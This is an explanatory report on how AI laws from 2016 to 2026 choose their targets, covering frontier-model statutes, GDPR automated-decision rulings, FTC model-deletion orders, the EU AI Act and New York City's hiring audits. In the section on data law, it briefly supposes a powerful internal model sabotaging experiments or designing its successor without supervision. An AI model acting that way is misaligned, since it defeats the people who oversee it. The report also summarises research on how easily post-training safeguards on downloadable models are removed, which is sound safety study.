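# What AI laws regulate: data, uses, models, compute and developers, 2016 to 2026

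## What a law about AI can attach to

AI regulation is the statutes, regulations and official guidance that govern how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. It includes broad laws such as the European Union's AI Act, US state laws such as California's law on the most advanced models, privacy rules that cover automated decisions, and export controls on the chips that AI developers buy.

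These laws differ in strictness and in what they regulate. A law can apply to a way of handling personal data, a use such as hiring, a trained model, the computing power used to train it, or the company that built it. This target is the law's regulatory object, and it largely determines which risks the law can address. A rule on hiring software, for example, does not cover dangerous research at a laboratory that sells no such software, while a job applicant whom a cheap program ranks near the bottom gets no protection from a rule on the largest laboratories.

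### Trigger, duty-bearer and duty

Arguments over whether to "regulate the model" or "regulate the use" tend to conflate a law's trigger (what makes it apply), its duty-bearer (who has to comply) and its duty (what they have to do). Legislators can change any one of these without changing the others.

Road traffic law is a familiar example. Before a manufacturer can sell a new type of car, an authority has to approve that type. The trigger is the sale, the duty-bearer is the manufacturer, and the duty is to meet technical standards for parts such as brakes and lights. Anyone who drives on a public road needs a licence, so there the trigger is driving, and the driver has to pass a test. A speed limit also binds the driver, but only on a particular stretch of road. Type approval addresses defects in the car and licensing addresses the driver's competence, so neither can replace the other. Governments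 can also make different people responsible for the same problem. If lorries go too fast, a government can fine the drivers or require manufacturers to fit a device that caps the speed, so agreeing that speed needs regulating does not settle which rule to pass.

California's law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) keeps the three parts fairly distinct. In AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53* (2025), the trigger is a model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The duty-bearer is the "frontier developer", meaning whoever has trained such a model or begun to train one. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer". Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, and must tell the state's Office of Emergency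 Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. A large one must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

Those duties depend little on the 10^26 threshold. Legislators could raise it tenfold, or replace it with a test of the developer's spending, and the reports would look much the same. California's Department of Technology must review the statute's definitions every year and recommend updates, but the statute requires no such review of the duties. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how complex the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Similarly, under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if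 its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can amend that figure as the technology changes.

A law's content can therefore change much more or much less than it appears to. In March 2026 New York amended its own frontier law, the RAISE Act, before it took effect. The original version identified large developers by what they had spent on computing, and the amended version identifies them by revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the core transparency requirements as "largely intact". But Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment also dropped a yearly independent audit and a ban on deploying any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Those changes to developers' duties were more consequential than the switch from compute spending to revenue.

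Laws can also combine objects. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, favour rules aimed at large AI companies, but note that a statute could use a model to trigger duties for the whole company. Under such a statute, a developer that had trained a single model above 10^26 operations would have to maintain its internal governance and its defences against sabotage by staff, even where these are unrelated to that model. California's law already does this in part, since the framework it requires must cover internal governance and the security of unreleased models.

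A law can place its duties on the person closest to the harm, but that person may have the least power to prevent it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) notes that enforcing rules against individual application developers might miss the largest firms, which have the most influence over where the technology goes. A law can also place duties on one party because of concerns about another. For example, Toner and Fist, summarising workshops that two Washington research centres held in 2023, discuss identity checks that cloud companies would run on customers who rent very large amounts of computing power.

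### The chain behind an AI service

A recruiter who asks a program to rank two hundred job applications is using the end product of a long production chain. The chain starts with specialised chips, which companies house by the thousand in data centres and often rent out. A developer gathers training data, such as text from the internet, and carries out a training run, in which the chips process the data and adjust a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until they produce useful output. The result is a model. A software company, which may also be the developer, builds the model into a product by adding a user interface, standing instructions, filters and a connection to the employer's files. The recruiter then uses the product to rank the applications.

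A law about AI can regulate chips and data centres, training data, the training run, the model, the product or its use. It can also regulate the developer, which usually chooses the data, pays for the training run and owns the model, and may sell the product too. Sometimes one company controls everything from the data centre to the app, and sometimes each part has a different owner. When the owners differ, a law that regulates the wrong part puts duties on someone who cannot carry them out.

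The boundary between model and product causes the most trouble. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of an AI system or a near-equivalent term, but only 43 of an AI model, and many of the model definitions were vague. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters plus the architecture, meaning the exact specification of how to apply those parameters to an input. A system is one or more models plus an interface to the outside world and any other components connected to them. On this view, the standing instructions that an app developer writes (the "system prompt") are part of the system, as is a database that the program searches for facts. A small set of extra trained parameters added to a model to specialise it is part of the model.

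A criminal case in Shanghai depended on this border. AlienChat, a companion app built on another company's language model, produced sexually explicit text at scale. Its two developers argued that the capacity for such text came with the model. According to Sun and colleagues, the court instead considered how the developers had written the system prompt and configured the safety constraints, and it convicted them in September 2025. The decision seems sensible on those facts, but it depends on the developers having changed something that mattered, and the case would have been harder to decide if they had offered the model unchanged.

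The distinction between a model and its uses matters more when the model is general-purpose. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The maker of a narrow model that reads X-rays can describe its use in advance, but the maker of a general-purpose model may not know that a customer's customer is using it to screen job applicants. The Act therefore separates the "provider", who develops a system or model (or has someone else develop it) and puts it on the market under its own name, from the "deployer", who uses a system under its own authority. In the hiring example, the employer screening applicants would be a deployer, the company that made the screening product would be the provider of the system, and the company that made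 the model would be the provider of the model.

### Proxies, and how well they fit

The danger an AI model poses is hard to measure, so legislators who want to regulate dangerous models use a proxy, a quantity that is easier to measure and tends to go along with danger. A minimum driving age, for example, is a proxy for maturity. It is over-inclusive because it keeps careful fifteen-year-olds off the road, and under-inclusive because it lets reckless forty-year-olds drive. Few people would abolish it for that reason. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who criticize the main proxy in AI law, accept that the law uses proxies all the time.

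That main proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares it to roughly the number of times the beads move on an abacus. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, which is a large practical advantage over testing a model's capabilities, since the tests generally have to wait until the model is trained. The weakness is that compute tracks risk only indirectly. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock and colleagues, 2024) describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A model trained with modest compute may be highly capable, and a highly capable model may be fairly harmless.

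One reason for the second mismatch is inference compute, the computing power a trained model uses each time someone runs it. Some models work through a problem at length before answering, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the same model reliably does better on many tasks when it has more time to work on them. A threshold on training compute does not account for computing power the user adds later.

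When a threshold covers too few or too many models, drafters can add a second test, joined by "or" to cover more models or by "and" to cover fewer. Bullock and colleagues found both approaches in successive drafts of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. An early draft covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* likely to perform as well as such a model would have in 2024. This would have included capable models that needed less compute. The final draft covered models only if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train, with a separate test for models fine-tuned from covered ones. The cost test would have excluded models that passed the compute threshold cheaply once compute prices had fallen.

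A company that falls outside a law's definition has no duties under it, so companies have good reason to fight over the definition or arrange their affairs around it. When the US Department of Energy decided in 2010 that a "small electric motor" could have up to three horsepower, the manufacturers' association sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was too powerful to be small, and lost. People also change their behavior to stay outside a rule. American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, and Toner and Fist point out that many people respond by splitting a large payment into several smaller ones. They expect AI developers to count compute in similarly creative ways if strict duties depend on the total.

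### Four test cases

Four hypothetical cases show how much depends on the object.

Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, and it unfairly marks down people with foreign-sounding names. The model inside may be small, cheap and years old. Toner and Fist stress that algorithmic discrimination does not mainly come from the most advanced systems, so a compute threshold would probably never cover this tool. A list of regulated uses would, such as Annex III of the EU AI Act, which names systems that "analyse and filter job applications". According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, such a system may count as high-risk even where a human recruiter formally makes the decision, if its output heavily influences who advances. A law based on uses must still divide the duties between the employer, the software vendor and the developer of the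 underlying model.

If a user gets a general-purpose model's help to break into a hospital's network and shut it down, the attack is already a crime, and a further rule on permitted uses of AI is unlikely to deter someone willing to commit it. It is more useful to ask what the law required the developer to do before releasing the model. But even a law that regulates developers may not cover this harm. Under California's statute, a cyberattack counts towards "catastrophic risk" only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, and only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. An attack in which a criminal directs the model step by step may not count.

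A developer might train a very powerful model and use it only for AI research inside the company, where it writes code, runs experiments and helps design its successor. A law triggered by a sale or public release would not apply to that model. The EU definition of a general-purpose model also expressly excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A law triggered by training would apply, though it might still impose few duties. California's main disclosure duty applies when a developer deploys a model, which the statute defines as making it available to a third party. For internal use, the state therefore relies mostly on the developer's own framework, periodic risk summaries and incident reports.

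A company can use a large model's outputs to train a much smaller one with similar abilities, a technique called distillation, and publish the small model for anyone to download. The small model's training compute may be far below any legal threshold. New York's law originally also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing had cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The 2026 amendment removed that provision. Once the small model is public, the company cannot recall the copies, and anyone who downloads one can run it without the filters a hosted product would have. People who modify the model further will mostly avoid a provider's duties too. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they take on those duties only if their changes use more than a third of the compute used to train the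 original model.

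## Rules on personal data and automated decisions, from 2016

In the mid-2010s, much of the worry about AI concerned software that judged people using records they could not see. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues), an investigation of COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. *Machine Bias* reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Credit scoring and targeted advertising raised similar worries. All of these systems used data about identifiable people, so a law on personal data could cover them without mentioning AI.

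Europe also already had data protection regulators and a law on automated decisions, so it didn't have to set up an AI agency or agree on a definition of AI first. Several countries had created data protection authorities in the 1970s, and a 1995 EU directive gave people a limited right to refuse important decisions made by a machine alone. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in April 2016 and began to apply in May 2018, replaced that directive and raised the maximum fine to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

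The GDPR applies to the processing of personal data, which means doing almost anything with information about an identifiable person, including collecting it. The main duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A controller needs a legal basis, such as consent, a contract, or a "legitimate interest" that the individual's own interests do not outweigh. Under the principle of purpose limitation in Article 5, it must also collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not then use the data in ways incompatible with them. For example, a shop that takes a customer's address to deliver a parcel cannot simply pass it to a credit-scoring company.

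### Automated decisions about individuals

Article 22 generally protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing", such as profiling, when those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists three exceptions in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*: express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. Even then, the organisation must provide safeguards, which may include a right to have a human step in.

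The word "solely" allows one company to compute a score and a second to make the decision, with each denying that it made an automated decision. SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, was in roughly this position. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA had supplied unfavourable information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had arrived at her score, it told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the weightings as a trade secret. It also maintained that the lenders made the decisions and it only gave them information.

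The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes was its first chance to interpret Article 22. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract, as quoted in Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Otherwise only the lender would have to give the applicant an explanation, even though only the agency could provide one. The ruling did not ban credit scoring. According to Heuking's *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023), the Court left it to the German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

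The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarizes a judgment on what a company must explain about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit as too weak. Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, since hardly any customer could understand it. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result could be more useful. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

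These rulings cover much of the first test case, the hiring software that marks down foreign-sounding names. If employers rely heavily on its ranking, the reasoning in SCHUFA probably makes the vendor responsible for an automated decision too, and a rejected applicant can ask what counted against her. But she has to suspect a problem first and then pursue it on her own. Even an honest account of her ranking may not reveal the bias, which often shows up only when someone compares thousands of applicants. Article 22 does not require the vendor to make that comparison before selling the software. The EU later tried to fill this gap with its rules on high-risk uses.

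### Deleting the model along with the data

If a company builds a model from data it had no right to use, an order to delete only the data lets it keep the model, the most valuable thing it got from the data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, therefore began ordering companies to delete the models too. American lawyers call this remedy "algorithmic disgorgement".

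One early target was Everalbum, a California company whose app stored people's photos. The FTC alleged in January 2021 that Everalbum had told users it would not apply facial recognition unless they switched it on, when for most users it was on by default and could not be turned off. The company had also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop its recognition technology, some of which it sold to business customers. It had also kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. The settlement, which the FTC finalized later that year, required Everalbum to delete those photos and any models and algorithms it had developed using users' photos or videos.

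A later order was the first to require the deletion of algorithms under the US children's privacy law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo ran a weight-loss app for children as young as eight and collected their data without proper parental consent. In March 2022 the FTC announced that the companies would pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out that the FTC never alleged that Kurbo had trained an algorithm on the data, so it is unclear whether there were any to destroy. The case is good evidence that model deletion was becoming a standard clause, but it does little to show that the clause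 changes what companies can do.

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, more often in mainly Black and Asian areas, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before installing it. The settlement of December 2023 barred the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the images and any algorithms built on them, and tell third parties to do the same. Most of the harm came from careless use, so the ban probably mattered more than the deletion.

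None of these cases involved a general-purpose model. A company ordered to delete a face-matching program can collect photos again with consent and train another at modest cost. A large language model learns from trillions of words, and its developer cannot reliably remove one person's contribution afterwards, so a deletion order could mean discarding the entire training run. Developers presumably know that a regulator would need to be very confident before ordering that over a privacy breach.

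### Italy and ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to test how far data law could be applied to such a model. Its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) traces the case to press reports of a bug in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023. Ten days later the authority temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data. ANSA's *Privacy watchdog blocks ChatGPT for illegal data harvesting* (2023) reported that the service would stay suspended in Italy during the investigation. The authority's objections went beyond the bug and included how OpenAI had trained the model. According to Simmons & Simmons' *The Italian supervisory authority temporarily suspended ChatGPT* (2023), the authority objected that OpenAI seemed to have no legal basis for using large amounts of personal data to train its algorithms.

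The ban quickly led OpenAI to make changes. In April the Garante agreed to lift it on conditions, and OpenAI brought ChatGPT back with a more visible privacy policy and a form that let Europeans opt out of having their data used for training, according to the IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) also lists an age check and argues that OpenAI would not have made such changes voluntarily. OpenAI did not have to retrain or withdraw the model.

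The formal case went much worse for the regulator. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. It found that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis for training before it started, had informed people poorly, and had no system for checking users' ages. It also found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 breach to the Garante and had not run an information campaign it had been ordered to run earlier. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the decision without ruling on any of these findings.

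The problem was jurisdiction. Under the EU's one-stop shop, the authority in the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment takes the lead on processing that affects people across the Union. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. In February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings, Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment. The Garante passed the breaches it regarded as continuing to the Irish regulator and kept those it considered finished. The judge held that this distinction had no legal basis. She relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, and ruled that any case without a final decision should have moved to Ireland.

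A developer under investigation can change its regulator partway through, but lawyers disagree about what happens to the original complaints. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) expects the Irish regulator to take them up. The European Law Blog article *Establish, Then Escape?* doubts that it can, because the conduct ended before OpenAI had any establishment in Ireland, and on that reading nobody can punish it. The article warns that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that a dozen European authorities are investigating, could escape pending fines in the same way by opening an EU office at the right moment. The 2019 opinion weakens this argument, because it has the lead authority continue a transferred case, which would be pointless if that authority could not act on earlier conduct. But the opinion is guidance, and the EU's own court has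 not settled the matter.

No other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period by March 2026, the Cross-Border Data Forum reports. Regulators achieved more through pressure and urgent action. After talks with the Irish regulator, Meta paused plans to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It resumed them nearly a year later, in May 2025, with better notices, an easier way to object and some removal of identifying details. X agreed to stop using EU users' public posts to train the chatbot Grok after the same regulator took it to the Irish High Court. Regulators still issue fines, but these can be small. In July 2026 the Garante fined the operator of the companion service Character.AI €158,000 for failings that included its privacy notice and its age checks, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor (2026) reported.

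### Whether a model contains personal data

The dispute over Meta's plans led Ireland's regulator to ask the EDPB whether the GDPR still applies to a model after training. A model's parameters are numbers, and nobody can look up a person's address in them. If those numbers are not personal data, a regulator can punish a company for the training but may have little power over the model afterwards.

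The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous depends on the model. A model built to imitate a particular person's voice contains personal data. Other models may have "absorbed" information about people in their parameters even though nobody intended it, and researchers have sometimes extracted such information. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract the personal data used in training is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, including by accident. Both assessments must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. The developer has to provide evidence that the model is anonymous.

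Under the opinion, if a model was trained unlawfully, regulators may fine the developer or order it to erase part of the dataset. Where that is not possible, they may order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate, and they may consider whether retraining would solve the problem. If the model still contains personal data and the same company uses it, the original breach may make that use unlawful too. If a different company deploys the model, regulators should ask whether it checked how the developer obtained the data. A hospital or bank that buys a model therefore has some reason to ask where the data came from, though it has little means of verifying the answer.

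If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, however, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, and the earlier breach does not affect later use. This makes sense for a privacy law, since the model no longer exposes anyone's personal data. A developer can therefore remove a model from the privacy regulator's authority by removing the personal data from it, without making the model less capable.

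Purpose limitation seems so far to have restrained the training of general-purpose models less than its wording would suggest. People post text online to talk to friends or sell a bicycle, and a developer that scrapes the text may not know what its customers will eventually do with the model. But the EDPB accepts that building a conversational agent to assist users may be a legitimate interest, so long as the data are necessary for it and people's own rights do not outweigh it. The EDPB's opinion does not analyse whether training is compatible with the purpose for which someone first collected the data, and leaves that to individual regulators.

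### Data duties as disclosure

Newer laws also regulate training data, but mostly by requiring developers to describe it. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using an official template. The duty began in August 2025 for new models, and providers of older ones have until August 2027. In the template, providers list the main datasets and name the largest sources of text scraped from the web. Legislators were thinking mainly of copyright holders, so the duty covers novels and newspaper articles as well as personal data.

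California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover where the data came from, whether they include personal information or copyrighted work, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The statute sets no penalty of its own. xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing among other things that the summaries would reveal trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued.

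*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, gave 13 companies an average score of 40 out of 100 for transparency, down from 58 a year earlier. The companies were among their least open about training data. The index uses its own criteria and came out before California's law took effect, so it does not measure legal compliance. But it suggests that developers were not becoming more open voluntarily, and that much will depend on how little detail regulators will accept. Even a very full summary of training data would be of limited use for safety. A list of websites helps a publisher find out whether a developer copied its articles, but a regulator could not use it to determine whether the model can help someone attack a power grid.

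### Dangerous abilities and lawful data

A model that can help a criminal break into a hospital's network learned how mostly from published code, technical manuals and security research. Very little of this material is personal data, and developers can often use it lawfully. Even if the developer removed every name from the training set and answered every request for an explanation, the model would be just as useful to the criminal.

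Data law is slightly better suited to a powerful model that a company uses only internally. The GDPR applies to the processing of personal data whether or not anything is sold, so a European regulator could investigate the training of a model that no customer will ever see. But the investigation would concern the people whose data was in the training set, and the GDPR gives the regulator no good reason to ask whether the model is sabotaging experiments or designing its successor unsupervised.

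A reasonable objection is that models also learn dangerous abilities from data. If a developer removes material about biological weapons from the training data, the model should know less about them. The EDPB already recommends a similar measure for privacy, which is to leave certain sources and categories of data out of a web scrape. Here the developer would filter out dangerous material instead of sensitive data.

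O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which automated filters had removed text related to biological threats. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about the subject and did no worse on unrelated tasks. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by training these models further on biothreat-related text, the models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text). Safeguards added after the main training had typically failed within a few dozen steps.

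This matters most for a small model that anyone can download. Users can remove its refusals fairly easily, but teaching it something it never learned takes data and effort, so filtering may be among the better protections available.

The same experiments also found a serious weakness, because the filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Researchers at Anthropic got a more modest result in 2025, when filtering cut a model's margin above random guessing by 33% on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is also unclear how well filtering works on much larger models, which may be able to work out some of what was removed. Filtering suits some dangers better than others. A developer can leave out papers on enhancing viruses and lose little that most customers want. But finding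 a software flaw in order to attack it takes much the same skill as finding it in order to fix it, so filtering out the material that teaches a model to attack software would also make it worse at fixing software.

A law requiring developers to filter training data would also have to identify the developers whose models could become dangerous, perhaps by the model's size or capabilities. The presence of personal data would be a poor criterion, since a hospital's appointment software is full of it and a model trained on virology papers may contain almost none.

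## Rules on high-risk uses, from early proposals to the delays and repeals of 2026

A job applicant who relies on data protection law has to suspect a biased ranking before she can challenge it. A law that lists hiring as a high-risk use can require a bias check before the software ranks her. New York City, Colorado and the EU have passed laws like this since 2021, but by December 2026 only New York City's had taken effect for hiring software.

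### Sector regulators, certification and robots

In 2016 the US government expected existing regulators to deal with most AI products. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report by the National Science and Technology Council, advised officials to check first whether current rules already covered a risk or needed adapting. Most respondents to the White House's request for public comments thought that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be a mistake at that time.

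The council's main examples were self-driving cars and drones. The Federal Aviation Administration had just allowed commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds, in daylight, no higher than 400 feet and within sight of a licensed operator. It planned to relax those limits as evidence of safe flying accumulated. None of the limits depended on the software flying the drone, so the agency didn't have to decide what counted as AI.

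This approach suits machines that each do one job, and the White House expected AI to stay that way for some time. The officials who introduced the report thought machines were very unlikely to match the breadth of human intelligence within 20 years. Worries about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", according to a line quoted in Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016).

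A panel convened by Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier. It thought attempts to regulate AI in general were misguided, because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ greatly between fields. But it wanted governments to hire more people who understood the technology.

In a 2016 article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, the American lawyer Matthew Scherer made a more ambitious proposal for a federal agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Developers could still sell uncertified systems but would be strictly liable for them, meaning they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful. The developer of a certified system would generally pay only if it had been negligent. Scherer also warned that regulators would struggle to monitor development itself, because people could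 build AI in scattered places with little visible infrastructure. That is less true of today's largest training runs, which need whole data centres.

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose rules on liability for damage caused by robots, along with a register of advanced robots and a European agency for robotics and AI. It also suggested considering giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", so that they could themselves be responsible for damage. This suggestion got most of the attention and a lot of criticism, and the Commission never took it up. The AI law that the Commission proposed four years later was closer to Scherer's idea of certification, but it made the checks compulsory and limited them to a list of uses.

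### The European Commission's 2021 proposal

The Commission published its proposal for an AI Act in April 2021 and modelled much of it on EU product safety law. Under that law, a toy manufacturer checks that a toy meets the EU's safety requirements, puts the CE mark on it and can then sell it anywhere in the Union. The Commission wanted to treat some AI systems similarly, and it sorted them by their intended use.

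It proposed to ban a few practices outright, including using subliminal techniques to manipulate people in harmful ways, exploiting the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people, and "social scoring" by public authorities. It also proposed to bar police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing child.

A system could count as high-risk either because it was part of a product that already needed an outside safety check, such as many medical devices, or because its use was listed in Annex III. That list covered eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, policing, migration, and the courts. The Commission could later add uses within these areas, but adding a ninth area would require new legislation. Chatbots and deepfakes were mostly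 subject only to a duty of disclosure, and the great majority of other systems were subject to no new duties.

Whether the law covered a system depended on its "intended purpose", as the provider described it in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company could therefore tell before it started selling a product whether the law applied, and a regulator could check this without measuring the software's capabilities.

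Suppose a company wants to sell a program that ranks job applications. The program is high-risk because its use is on the Annex III list, but none of the bans applies to it. Before selling it, the company has to identify and reduce its risks. It must examine its training and test data for possible bias and make sure the data represent the people the program will rank. It also has to write technical documentation, make the program keep logs, and design it so that a person can understand and override its output.

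The company then assesses whether the program meets the requirements, signs a declaration, applies the CE mark and registers the program in a public EU database. For hiring tools, no outside body has to check this assessment. After the sale, the company must monitor the program's performance and report serious incidents.

The employer has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, feed the program relevant data, watch for problems and keep the logs. If something goes seriously wrong, it must stop using the program and tell the provider. The 2021 text set fines of up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover for using a banned system or breaking the data rules. The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, lowered the maximum for breaches of the high-risk duties to €15 million or 3%.

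This fills much of the gap that the GDPR's Article 22 leaves for the applicant with a foreign-sounding name. But the vendor checks its own work, and the proposal didn't say how much bias was too much or how to measure it. The Commission left those details to technical standards that European standards bodies would write later. The proposal also gave the applicant no right to complain. The final Act added one, along with a right to an explanation of some decisions.

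The scheme works less well for general-purpose models. If the employer pastes the applications into a general chatbot whose developer never intended it for hiring, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system under the final Act. It then takes on all of a provider's duties, including examining training data it has never seen.

### Britain's principles and China's rules on public services

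Britain also wanted to regulate uses, but without a list of high-risk ones. The government's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision. The government planned no new statute at first. It argued that risks vary widely even within a single sector. At a power station, for example, a program that looks for superficial scratches on machinery is much less dangerous than one that controls the machinery.

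That criticism of Annex III is fair, because the annex has to define high-risk uses in advance. But nobody in Britain would have to check a hiring tool before it went on sale. The equality and data protection regulators could each act under their existing laws, probably after someone had complained.

China's rules apply mainly to services offered to the public. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to let users switch off personalised recommendations. Companies whose services can shape public opinion must also register their algorithms with the government. Rules on synthetic images, audio and video followed in January 2023, and rules on generative AI in August 2023. Under the generative AI rules, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must use lawfully obtained training data and is responsible for the chatbot's output, which must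 uphold "core socialist values". These rules do not cover organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China.

These rules therefore give the Chinese government considerable control over a popular chatbot before its launch, but much less over a model that a laboratory keeps for its own research or a private screening tool that an employer buys. This makes sense if the main worry is what the public reads, but it would be a strange choice if the worry were unfair hiring or dangerous research.

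### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best test so far of a use-based AI law, because the city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool for hiring or promotion must get an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates "impact ratios". If a tool advances 50% of the white applicants and 35% of the Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.7. As a rule of thumb, American regulators have long suspected discrimination when the ratio is below 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, although it may face a lawsuit under other laws.

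For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as a determined job seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted audit reports and 12 had posted notices.

The 95% figure does not measure how many employers broke the law. Some used no such tool, and some may have sent their notices by email. More importantly, the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using identical software can therefore have different duties, and outsiders cannot see how much weight either gives to the score. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.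 One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

The published audits were also suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fell below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Not publishing may be sensible for the employer, because the fine is at most $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year, and a bad audit could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination claim. Metaxa and colleagues (2025) could find only 116 public audits by November 2024, more than a year after enforcement began.

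New York City did little to detect violations of its AI hiring law. The State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

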